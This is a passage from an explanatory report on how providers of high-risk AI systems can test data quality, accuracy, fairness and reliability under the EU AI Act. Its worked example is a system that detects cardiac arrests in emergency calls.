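When true cases are rare, even a tiny error rate in the labels can change whether the system passes. Suppose a full year of calls includes 2,000 true arrests and 198,000 other calls, and the labels wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 of the other calls as arrests. That adds 198 false arrests to the reference labels. The system correctly raises no alert for almost all of them, but the test counts each of these calls as a miss. The measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 82%, so the system fails the 85% limit even though its true sensitivity is above it.

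Errors in the other direction make the system look better than it is. If 100 of the 200 arrests that it misses are labelled as non-arrests, only 1 label in 2,000 is wrong, but the system appears to catch 1,800 of 1,900 arrests, and its measured sensitivity rises to almost 95%.

The first kind of mistake is fairly easy to find, because the provider can recheck every call labelled as an arrest. Overlooked arrests are much harder to find, because 100 of them are spread among almost 200,000 calls. If the provider relabelled 3,000 of these calls at random, it would find one or two overlooked arrests on average and would have roughly a one in five chance of finding none. Finding none would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.1%, so there could still be almost 200 overlooked arrests. Comparing the calls with hospital and death registers is likely to be more effective than listening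 to more calls.

Providers often save time by rechecking only the calls where the system and the label disagree. This corrects label errors that made the system look worse than it is, but misses those that made it look better. An assessor should ask how the provider chose which labels to recheck, and whether the people rechecking them could see the system's answer.

### Keeping test calls out of training

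Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the system during development. The system can then do well on the test by recognising calls used in its development, so the result no longer predicts how well it will handle new ones.

The simplest overlap between training and test data is identical files, which a computer can find in minutes. But three bystanders may phone about the same collapse, producing three different recordings with the same address, patient and background shouting. If two of the calls are in the training data and one is in the test data, no file appears twice, but the system has already been trained on most of the information in the test call. The same problem arises if one dataset contains a call and the other contains a trimmed copy, a copy in another format or a transcript.

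Davenport's outline of prEN 18284 includes the "semantic independence of testing data". This most naturally means that test items must differ from training items in content, not just in file name. How much they must differ depends on the use. Two calls from the same street are probably independent for an arrest detector, but may not be for a system that estimates how dangerous a neighbourhood is.

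Suppose that a fifth of the arrests in the test come from incidents that also appear in the training data. The system flags 99% of these but only 84% of the others, so its measured sensitivity is 87%. With 2,000 arrests in the test, that result would pass the 85% limit. The system should fail, because its true sensitivity for new callers is 84%.

The provider can prevent this by keeping all calls about one incident, and all calls from one phone number, together in either the training set or the test set. It can also train on older calls and test on newer ones, which is closer to how the system will work after release. The strictest version is to keep all the calls from one emergency service for the test. This removes a lot of training data from use, but it shows whether the system has merely learned the habits of particular dispatchers.

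Some leakage occurs within a single recording. Once dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest, they tell the caller to start chest compressions. A system that is given the whole call can learn to detect that instruction instead of the arrest. It will then do very well in the test but be useless in practice, because its alert comes after the dispatcher has recognised the arrest. The provider can expose this by counting an alert only if it comes before the instruction.

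Developers can also leak information from the test data into the system through their own decisions. If they adjust the system after seeing the test result and then test it again on the same calls, those calls have in effect become validation data. The provider should limit access to the test data and record each use.

### Writing down the gaps

No provider will fill every gap in its data before release. Article 10 requires providers to identify the gaps that prevent compliance and explain how they can address them, so not reporting a known gap is worse than having one, and a vague admission that "some groups may be underrepresented" is not much better than not reporting it.

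A useful entry states the number of cases and how it affects the claim. The provider might write that the test contains 50 arrests among second-language callers, that the system flagged 45, and that the true sensitivity for this group could therefore be as low as 79%. It could also commit to collecting another 150 arrests over the next 18 months and warn the emergency service in the instructions for use. An assessor can check all of this and decide whether the system should go on sale before the 18 months are over.

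### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To check whether the system works equally well for different ethnic groups, the provider must know each caller's ethnicity. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats this as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

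The Act originally dealt with the clash in Article 10(5), which the Digital Omnibus replaced in July 2026 with a new Article 4a. It allows the provider of a high-risk system to use these data exceptionally, where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out, the provider must meet six conditions on top of the ordinary data protection rules:

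- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use technically and protects the data with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
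- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why others were not enough.

The amendment kept the same conditions and mainly changed who may rely on them. Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems, whereas Article 4a also covers their deployers, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that bias can also arise from what deployers do, and in systems that aren't high-risk, such as some tools that assess permit applications. The article gives these additional users a permission but no duty to look for bias.

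The EU's data protection authorities had asked that the processing remain strictly necessary and its scope be clear, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps the strict necessity requirement. The wider permission applies from 2 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, so a provider can look for bias now, before the duty to do so applies in December 2027.

For the emergency-call system, the first condition means starting with less sensitive information. The language of the call may be enough to find most of the differences, although even language can suggest ethnic origin. Article 4a also doesn't cover the system's ordinary training. Emergency calls contain a lot of health data, and the provider needs another legal basis to use them for anything other than addressing bias.

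The ban on sharing is a practical problem because the emergency service, or a health authority, is more likely than the provider to know the callers' backgrounds. Since the amendment, the service can run the comparison itself and give the provider only the totals for each group. An outside assessor would probably also have to work from totals. Once the data are deleted, the provider can't repeat the same test on the next version of the system, so it should at least keep the method and the aggregate results.

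The drafters of prEN 18284 were not standardising these conditions in 2025. Davenport explains that they are a conditional permission rather than a requirement, that the committee lacked expertise, and that nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". Providers will need guidance from data protection authorities more than from a technical standard.

### When the provider can't see the training data

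Many providers no longer train a model from scratch. The provider of the emergency-call system might start from a general-purpose speech model that another company trained on a huge collection of recordings. The provider can't inspect those recordings, so it can't say whether they were representative or how many labels were wrong.

The Act doesn't make clear what Article 10 requires in this case. Systems that don't use techniques "involving the training of AI models" have to meet the data requirements only for their testing data. A provider that only writes instructions for an existing model could argue that it trains nothing. But somebody did train the model, and the Act defines training data as data used to fit the system's parameters, regardless of who collected them. If the provider trains the model further on its own emergency calls, the exception doesn't apply, but the status of the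 original recordings remains uncertain.

The lenient reading is more workable, because a strict one would keep almost every system built on such a model off the market. But a provider without access to the training data can find a weakness only if it thinks to test for it. If the training data lacked a particular dialect, the model will fail on it, and the provider won't notice unless the test includes callers who speak it. Providers that know less about the training data therefore need broader tests.

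Leakage is also harder to rule out. If the test includes emergency calls published online, the original developer may have trained the model on them. The provider should test on calls that were never public or that took place after the developer finished training the model. It should also record which version it tested, since the developer may later replace the model with one trained on more data.

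The provider should ask the developer which languages and types of recordings the training data include, and record any unanswered question as a gap. A good test on new, well-labelled calls is better evidence of sensitivity than a description of the training data. But the test can't show where the training recordings came from or why they were first collected, and Article 10 covers both.

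## Measuring error

The provider of the emergency-call system now has a limit to meet and labelled calls to test on, so it can run the software and count the mistakes. But it can correctly report the same counts as a score of 98% or 31%, depending on which measure it uses.

### What the provider must declare

Article 15 makes the provider declare accuracy levels and metrics. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the declared levels must be ones that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, not just targets. The provider must also name any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them, such as a bad phone line. The instructions must include results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

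Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, is stricter. According to a non-binding guide on accuracy from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025), the annex requires the provider to document accuracy for specific groups, without the qualifier "when appropriate", and to explain why its metrics suit the system. An assessor could therefore read about a weakness that the emergency service never learns of. That would be hard to defend for a system that handles calls from the whole population.

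The Act doesn't define accuracy, and the Commission's request to the standards bodies uses the word to mean a system's general ability to do its task. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, points out that this could include the time a system takes or the completeness of its output. Schnurr would decide which of these to count based on the risks the system poses. Speed would therefore count for the emergency-call system, but not for a system that scores exams, because an extra minute there harms no one.

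### The table of outcomes

Every call ends in one of four ways. In a year of 200,000 calls, the example system produces these totals:

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 3,960 | 5,760 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 194,040 | 194,240 |
| All calls | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

All the common metrics for a yes-or-no system come from these four counts:

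| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1,800 / 2,000 | 90% |
| Specificity | 194,040 / 198,000 | 98% |
| Precision | 1,800 / 5,760 | 31% |
| Overall accuracy | (1,800 + 194,040) / 200,000 | 97.9% |
| F1 score | 2 × 1,800 / (2 × 1,800 + 3,960 + 200) | 46% |

The emergency-call system's overall accuracy is 97.9%, but a program that never flags anything would score 99%, because it would be right about all 198,000 calls without an arrest. AESIA recommends comparing systems with a trivial baseline like this, which always gives the most common answer, though not as the only comparison. Advertising the system as "97.9% accurate" would be truthful but would mislead most buyers.

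Precision is much worse, since more than two in three flags are false. But a flag raises the probability of a cardiac arrest from 1% to 31%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. Whether 31% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. It probably is if the dispatcher asks two more questions about the patient's breathing. It would be far too low for a system whose flags lead the police to search people's homes.

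The F1 score combines sensitivity and precision in one number, which makes it popular for ranking models. It gives equal weight to a missed cardiac arrest and a false flag, although the missed arrest is worse for an emergency service.

The choice of metric can change whether a system appears better or worse than people. Schnurr proposes the average accuracy of humans as a lower bound for a high-risk system. In the Copenhagen trial, the software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers but also raised more false alarms. If 1 call in 100 concerns an arrest, the dispatchers' overall accuracy would be 99.4% and the software's 97.3%, which puts the software below the human bound even though it finds more arrests. A requirement that a system be at least as accurate as a human therefore also needs to specify the metric.

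### Why a standard can't name one metric

Schnurr considers it infeasible for a uniform standard to set the metrics, thresholds and measurement methods for every high-risk system. The examples in the Spanish guide support this. AESIA's imaginary provider uses the area under the ROC curve for a system that separates true complaints from false ones. This area is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen true complaint higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. For a system that recommends employees for promotion, it uses discounted cumulative gain, which is higher when the best candidates are nearer the top of the ranked list.

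Neither metric would be enough for emergency calls. Dispatchers don't work from a ranked list of the day's callers. The area under the ROC curve is more useful, but it summarises performance across all alert thresholds, including many that no service would use, and it doesn't give the number of missed arrests at the provider's chosen threshold.

International standards already offer a range of ways to measure error. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), usually called TS 4213, covers systems that sort things into classes. Its controls include representative data, limits on leakage and the quality of the reference labels. It has separate metrics for systems that choose one of several classes and those that can assign several labels at once, and it also covers speed and energy consumption. The draft that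 will replace it, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), adds systems that predict quantities, form groups or make recommendations. This replacement reached the formal draft stage on 29 May 2026.

Two other standards cover particular kinds of input, ISO/IEC 23282 for evaluating language systems and prEN 18281 for computer vision. Portail Qualité listed both as under development in July 2026. The emergency-call system processes speech and sorts calls into two classes, so its provider might need both 23282 and 4213.

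The European standard on accuracy is to be prEN 18229-4. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project. The standard will presumably reuse some text from the earlier combined draft on accuracy and robustness. According to ETUC, the working group was about to send that draft to the Commission in February 2026.

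A horizontal standard could still require the provider of every yes-or-no system to publish the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), not just the metric it prefers. Any reader could then calculate the other metrics. If the provider tested on all known arrests but only a sample of the other calls, it would also have to state the size of the sample so that readers could correct the precision.

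### Choosing the alert threshold

The emergency-call system gives each call a score and flags the call if the score passes the alert threshold. By lowering the threshold, the provider exchanges missed arrests for false flags. Three possible settings might look like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed arrests | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.5% | 400 | 990 | 62% |
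| Chosen | 90% | 98% | 200 | 3,960 | 31% |
| Low | 95% | 95% | 100 | 9,900 | 16% |

The chosen threshold detects 200 more arrests than the high threshold but produces 2,970 more false flags, or about 15 for each additional arrest. Moving on to the low threshold adds about 59 false flags per additional arrest. Doctors and dispatchers should decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because they know how much ambulance time a false flag takes up.

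A provider that tunes its system for overall accuracy or F1 score can easily choose the wrong threshold. Both measures are best at the high threshold, which misses 400 arrests a year and doesn't meet the 85% limit.

The emergency service can calculate the threshold once it decides how many false flags it would accept to detect one more arrest. Suppose it would accept 50. Measured in false flags, flagging a call with probability p of an arrest has an expected benefit of 50 × p and an expected harm of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/51, so the system should flag every call with a probability above about 2%. The value the service puts on saving a life makes this threshold lower than many people would expect for a medical alarm.

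AESIA recommends that providers explain why they chose a threshold, and suggests an interactive slider that shows the metrics at different settings. A slider is a good way to explain the trade-off to a buyer. But if the emergency service can also change the threshold in the live system, the provider has to declare results for the whole permitted range, because the figures of 90% and 98% apply at only one setting.

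### Calibration

The 2% rule works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often the predicted event happens. For example, about 30% of calls with a score of 0.3 should turn out to be cardiac arrests.

Scores often fail this test because developers train on data with a far higher share of true cases than occurs in real use. Suppose that half of the training calls were cardiac arrests, but only 1% of real calls are. Among training calls scored 0.9, arrests outnumber other calls by 9 to 1. Among real calls with the same score, the odds fall to 9 to 99, so when a dispatcher's screen shows "90% probability of cardiac arrest", the true probability is only about 8%.

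The provider can correct the scores with the same calculation if it knows the base rate where the system will run. The correction doesn't change the order of the calls, so the area under the ROC curve stays the same. A provider that measures only that area won't notice that its probabilities are wrong.

To check calibration, the provider groups the test calls by score and compares the scores in each group with the actual outcomes. Among 1,000 calls with scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3, there should be about 250 arrests. The check needs a lot of data, particularly around the threshold. The provider still needs the other metrics, because a system that gives every call a probability of 1% can be perfectly calibrated on average and have no practical value.

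AESIA advises providers to include a measure of uncertainty with each output if they can. In its promotion example, several models assess each employee, and the provider derives a confidence value from their answers. But models trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer, so the provider also has to compare these confidence values with real outcomes.

### Allowing for chance

The provider's criterion uses a 95% confidence interval because the measured sensitivity depends partly on which calls happen to be in the test. If the provider repeated the test many times with new calls and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

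For a share such as sensitivity, the Wilson interval is a good choice. Its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured share, n is the number of arrests in the test, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler formula in many textbooks leaves out the terms with z² and fails when the result is close to 100%. If a system found 15 of 15 arrests, the simple formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if a perfect record in 15 calls proved that the system never errs. The Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

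The provider decided before testing that the lower end of the interval must be at least 85%:

| Arrests found | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% | Fails |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | Passes |

The software may be identical in both rows. With 100 arrests, there just isn't enough evidence to rule out a true sensitivity below 85%.

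The pass with 200 arrests is very narrow. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a more cautious standard method, has a lower end of 84.98% for the same result, so the system would fail. A provider that chooses between the two methods after the test can choose whether it passes. The test plan therefore has to specify the method, and a standard could easily require that.

The provider should also make the test large enough that an adequate system is unlikely to fail by chance. A system with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass a test with 200 arrests only about 56% of the time. With 500 arrests, it would pass about 92% of the time.

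Specificity is easier to estimate precisely because calls without an arrest are so common. If the system wrongly flags 400 of 20,000 such calls, the interval for its false-flag rate runs from about 1.8% to 2.2%.

Comparing two versions of the system requires a different method, such as McNemar's test, which is one of several that AESIA lists. ISO/IEC (2022) also has a chapter on tests of significance. Suppose a new version finds 184 of the 200 arrests and the old one found 180 of the same 200. McNemar's test uses only the calls on which the versions differ. If the new version found 10 arrests that the old one missed but missed 6 that the old one found, chance alone would split those 16 calls at least that unevenly about 45% of the time, so the test gives little reason to think that the new version is better. Someone should still listen to the six calls that the new version missed, as they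 may have something in common.

Confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the sample. They don't account for wrong labels, calls from the wrong population, or a new emergency service with different phones. The usual formulas also assume that the calls are independent, so three calls about the same collapse shouldn't count as three separate cardiac arrests.

### Disputed labels and missing outcomes

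Schnurr quotes an ISO definition of accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". A hospital record usually shows whether a patient's heart had stopped, but no record can show whether an essay deserved 14 or 15 points out of 20, so an essay scorer can only be measured against accepted values. A scorer with an "error rate" of 10% disagrees with particular examiners 10% of the time, and another pair of examiners might have disagreed with each other just as often. The provider should also measure how often examiners disagree with each other, because a system can't sensibly be expected to agree with them more than they agree among themselves.

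Even whether a call was a cardiac arrest can be uncertain. Suppose the test contains 200 clear arrests and another 20 calls on which the doctors who reviewed the records disagree. The system flags 180 of the clear arrests and 5 of the doubtful calls. Its sensitivity is 90% if the doubtful calls don't count as arrests, and it passes. Counting them as arrests lowers its sensitivity to 84% (185 of 220) and the lower end of the interval to 79%, and the system fails.

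The provider should not drop the doubtful calls without disclosing it, since such calls will occur in use. It should decide in advance how to count them and report the result both ways. If the two results lead to different decisions, as they do here, the dispute matters and the assessor can ask for more evidence about those 20 patients.

A system's decisions sometimes determine which outcomes can be observed. Imagine a bank whose credit system approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants. A year later, the bank knows that 300 of the 6,000 have defaulted. It doesn't know how many of the other 4,000 would have defaulted, because they never received loans. The system may have refused thousands of reliable customers, and the bank's records would not show these errors.

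To estimate how many of the applicants its system refuses would repay, the bank could lend to a random sample of them. If it lends to 200 and 30 default, the default rate among all refused applicants is probably between 11% and 21%, so at least three-quarters would repay. Whether the bank is wrong to refuse them depends on how much it loses on each default.

Random approvals cost money, and in other settings they are unacceptable. No court would release dangerous prisoners at random to test a risk score. The provider can instead use two weaker methods: using records from before the system existed, or comparing strict officials with lenient ones who handled similar cases. If neither is possible, the provider should declare that it has measured errors only among the people the system selected.

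This problem is milder for the emergency-call system, because hospital and death registers can supply most of the outcomes for patients no ambulance crew examined.

### Text with no single right answer

The emergency-call system might also write a short summary of each call for the ambulance crew. Two good summaries of the same call can share almost no words, so the provider can't just check whether the output matches a reference label.

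Automatic text metrics are easy to run, but they don't measure whether a summary is true. Some count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. "The patient is breathing" and "the patient is not breathing" would score very well against each other. In its complaint example, AESIA treats perplexity as a metric of accuracy. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts each next word in a text, so a false summary in ordinary medical language can also score well on it.

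The guide's baselines are also weak. Those for language models include BERT and GPT-1 to GPT-3, and GPT-3 dates from 2020. Almost any system a company might sell in 2026 would beat them. AESIA does tell providers to update their benchmarks as the field advances, which matters more here than the list itself.

Human rating comes closer to measuring what the provider wants to know. Experts could score each summary from one to five, but different raters may give the same summary different scores. A checklist works better, with items such as whether the summary correctly states if the patient is breathing and whether it includes anything the caller never said. Raters must listen to the recording to answer, because a summary that leaves out a severe allergy can still read well. They also tend to overrate fluent text, and their attention drops if serious mistakes are rare. At five minutes per call,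 checking 10,000 summaries would take more than 800 hours.

Many developers therefore let a second language model do the scoring. This model, often called an "LLM judge", can read all 10,000 summaries in an afternoon. It has faults of its own:

- It often prefers whichever of two answers comes first. The provider can run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.
- It tends to reward length, so a padded summary may beat a short one that a crew could read at a glance.
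- It may favour text from its own model family. A judge from another developer reduces this problem, although models with similar training data can still share blind spots.
- Its verdicts can change when its developer updates it or when someone rewords its instructions, so the provider has to record the exact version and wording.

The judge model can also miss errors in its source material. If it checks a summary against the same automatic transcript the summariser used, and the speech recogniser dropped the word "not", the summary will contain a dangerous mistake that the judge will not detect. At least some checks have to use the original recording.

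The provider can treat the judge as a measuring instrument and test it against experts. Suppose the judge marks 8% of the summaries as dangerously wrong. On a sample that experts have also checked, it catches 70% of the dangerous summaries and wrongly marks 5% of the sound ones. If d is the true share of dangerous summaries, then

0.70 × d + 0.05 × (1 − d) = 0.08

which gives d ≈ 4.6%, a little over half of what the judge reported.

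This correction is fragile when errors are rare. If the judge wrongly marks 7% of the sound summaries instead of 5%, the estimate falls from 4.6% to 1.6%. A sample of a few hundred summaries can't reliably distinguish 5% from 7%. For rare and dangerous mistakes, it's safer to have experts review every summary the judge marks, plus a random sample of the others, which still saves a great deal of work.

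ISO/IEC 23282 should help with choosing a method. ETUC reports that it covers numerical metrics and other methods, and how to select, apply and interpret them. ISO/IEC has also approved a new project, number 26200, on evaluating large language models. Even with both, someone who has worked in an ambulance is still needed to judge which mistakes in a summary are dangerous.

### Errors by group

The test with 200 arrests included 15 calls from people speaking a second language. The system found 12 of these arrests (80%), compared with 168 of the other 185 (91%). Fifteen calls are too few to show whether the system works less well for second-language speakers. The interval for 12 of 15 runs from 55% to 93%, so the system may work as well for these callers as for others, or it may miss nearly half of their arrests.

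Some providers would report this as "no significant difference between groups", which is technically correct but quite misleading, because a test this small would detect only the most extreme differences. Declaring "12 of 15" and the interval would be more honest.

Checking many groups can produce false alarms. If a provider compares 20 groups with the average and the system performs equally well for all of them, there's a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the comparisons are independent. A provider should name the groups it cares about most before the test. It can treat unexpected differences in other groups as a reason to collect more data.

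The next difficulty is mathematical, so larger samples would not remove it. In a hypothetical example, two groups of callers each make 100,000 calls. The system has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, but cardiac arrests are half as common in the second group, perhaps because its members are younger.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Arrests | 1,000 | 500 |
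| Arrests flagged (sensitivity 90%) | 900 | 450 |
| False flags (specificity 98%) | 1,980 | 1,990 |
| Precision | 31% | 18% |

By one measure, the system is perfectly fair, because a patient in arrest has the same chance of a flag in either group. By another, it's unfair, because a flag for someone in group B is much more likely to be false. The formula for precision shows why:

precision = sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

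If base rates differ between groups, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity for each group can't also have the same precision for each, unless it misses every arrest or raises no false flags.

The provider could raise the threshold for group B until its precision reached 31%, but the system would then detect fewer of that group's cardiac arrests. Making flags equally precise for both groups would therefore lead to more deaths in group B, which seems a bad trade-off for an emergency service. By contrast, when a system flags benefit claimants for a fraud investigation, the flag itself does the harm, so a group whose members face more false accusations has good reason to object.

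### What prEN 18283 asks and what equality law leaves open

DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a November 2026 edition of prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias. According to its scope, the draft defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers the data developers use to build or assess a system and bias that comes from the algorithm's design. A provider who follows it would have to look for unequal errors and address them. The scope includes no maximum gap between groups.

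The draft includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". ETUC describes the draft's subject more narrowly, as bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. If a provider specifies from the start that its system only has to work well for native speakers, then on a narrow reading, poor results for everyone else would be part of the specification and outside the standard. Under EU law, whether a practice is indirectly discriminatory depends on its effects and doesn't require intent, so a provider could follow such a standard and still discriminate.

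EU equality law sets no general numerical threshold for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic, such as an ethnic origin, at a "particular disadvantage". An organisation can justify the practice if the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Courts decide both questions case by case. By contrast, American hiring guidelines from 1978 set a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

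A fixed number would also fit the legal test badly. Two systems could both detect arrests at a rate 5 percentage points lower for second-language callers than for others. One provider has used every recording it could get, and no other system does better. The other left out foreign-language calls to save money on translators. Only the first provider has a good argument that the gap was unavoidable. A court might also ask how well dispatchers do without the system. If they miss even more of these callers' arrests than the system does, using the system could reduce the inequality.

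*Standardised bias?* doubts that standards bodies can resolve such questions by consensus, and notes that the specification on unwanted bias that the bodies adopted in 2024 avoids these questions. In a January 2025 draft of its revised request, the Commission told the bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights. That expertise would improve the text, but lawyers couldn't tell the bodies what threshold to use, because the law doesn't set one.

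The standard could still require the provider to choose a measure openly. Before the test, the provider would name the groups, the measure it wants to equalise and the largest gap it will accept. Afterwards it would publish the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group, so that anyone who prefers another measure can calculate it. For the emergency-call system, the measure should be sensitivity, because missing a cardiac arrest can be fatal, whereas a false flag usually wastes a few minutes.

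## Verifying reliability beyond the test set

The emergency-call system passed its test by finding 180 of 200 cardiac arrests. Those 200 calls came over particular phone lines, and one version of the software analysed them on one set of servers. The emergency service will use the system on new calls for years. The provider therefore also needs evidence of how the system behaves when conditions change and how often it stops working altogether.

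### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Accuracy is how often the system's outputs are right under the tested conditions. Robustness is its ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions are disturbed or differ from those tested. Reliability is the probability that it works without a specified failure over a stated period or number of uses.

A system can be accurate without being robust, and vice versa. If the emergency-call system finds 90% of cardiac arrests on clear lines but only 60% when a mobile connection drops parts of the sound, it is accurate on clear lines but not robust. A program that never flags anything is perfectly robust, because noise never changes its answer, but it is useless because it misses every cardiac arrest.

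A good model can also run on an unreliable server. Suppose the server hangs once a week and takes an hour to restart. At about 23 calls an hour, the system would miss about 1,200 calls a year, including 12 cardiac arrests. Its sensitivity over the year would fall only from 90% to 89.5%, so hardly anyone would notice the problem from that figure.

A reliability claim has to specify which failure it covers. A good choice here is a silent failure, in which the system doesn't analyse a call and the dispatcher gets no warning. The provider might claim that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 calls, or fewer than 20 a year. A missed arrest would be a poor choice, because the system misses one in ten arrests even when everything works.

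Some standards define reliability and robustness differently. In the quality model of ISO/IEC 25059, robustness is part of reliability. An assessor who reads that a system is "reliable" should first find out which definition the provider used.

### What Article 15 leaves unclear

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its lifecycle. The system must also be resilient to errors and faults, both within it and in its environment. The provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

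Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find that the Act defines neither "consistent" performance nor "lifecycle". Consistency could mean that the system always gives the same answer for the same call, or that its sensitivity stays the same from year to year. It can't sensibly mean identical results every month, because the service has only about 167 arrests a month. Even if the true sensitivity stayed at 90%, the monthly figure would usually vary between about 85% and 95% by chance. *Recital 74* of the Act clarifies the term a little by linking consistent performance to the system's intended purpose, so a system meant only for landline calls need not perform consistently on mobile calls.

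Two phrases in the article are also hard to reconcile. An "appropriate" level of robustness lets the provider weigh the benefit of another safeguard against its cost, but "as resilient as possible" seems to require every safeguard that exists. Nolte and colleagues discuss this difference and the one between a model and the system around it. The Act's duty applies to the system, so a provider could compensate for a model that performs poorly on bad audio by detecting such audio and warning the dispatcher.

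The article has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs might influence later inputs. Suppose the emergency-call system learned every night from the cases that dispatchers had marked as arrests. Dispatchers would overlook some arrests because the system hadn't flagged them, and the system would then learn from those calls that such callers don't need an alert. The same loop can develop more slowly if the provider retrains the system once a year on the same records. The rule doesn't clearly cover yearly retraining, but a careful provider would treat it the same way.

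*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that Article 15 regulates performance through substitutes such as accuracy and robustness, and never directly requires a system to do what people expect of it. The paper considers robustness the most useful of these for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, because accuracy assumes a fixed standard for the right answer.

### How many failure-free calls a claim needs

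Suppose that the rate of silent failures is p for every call, and that what happens on one call doesn't affect the next. The probability of n calls in a row without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n

If the provider has observed such a run, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

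p ≈ 3/n

To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 calls, the provider therefore needs about 30,000 calls without a single failure (29,956 to be exact). Stricter claims quickly become expensive:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free calls needed | Time at 200,000 calls a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 to 6 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 weeks |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 years |
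| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 15,000 years |

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A claim about failures during cardiac arrests alone is much harder to support, because this service would take 15 years to collect data on 30,000 arrests.

The system also has to be much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true rate of 1 failure in 30,000 calls, a third of the claimed rate, would get through 30,000 calls without a failure only 37% of the time. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the provider needs about 47,000 calls in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. The test plan should state in advance whether the provider may extend the test.

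### What two papers from 1993 showed

This arithmetic became a serious problem for aviation when computers took over flight controls. Two papers published in 1993 set out the consequences. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, applied the same formula for independent trials to a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies tested at once, the first failure would be expected after about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

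They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the gains from fixing faults slow down. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In the paper's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

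Neither paper shows that testing is useless for ordinary reliability claims. Butler and Finelli calculated that even extreme reliability is measurable if a system receives few inputs and engineers can test it much faster than real time. The emergency-call system is closer to this case than a flight computer is, because the provider can replay a year of recorded calls on many machines at once. It also needs less reliability, since a dispatcher answers every call anyway. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that even a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk, because the human task it replaces often goes wrong.

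In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier work after almost twenty years and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and to how testers decide whether an output is correct. In the emergency-call system, a script can detect silent failures by checking whether each call received a score, but identifying a missed cardiac arrest requires the hospital record.

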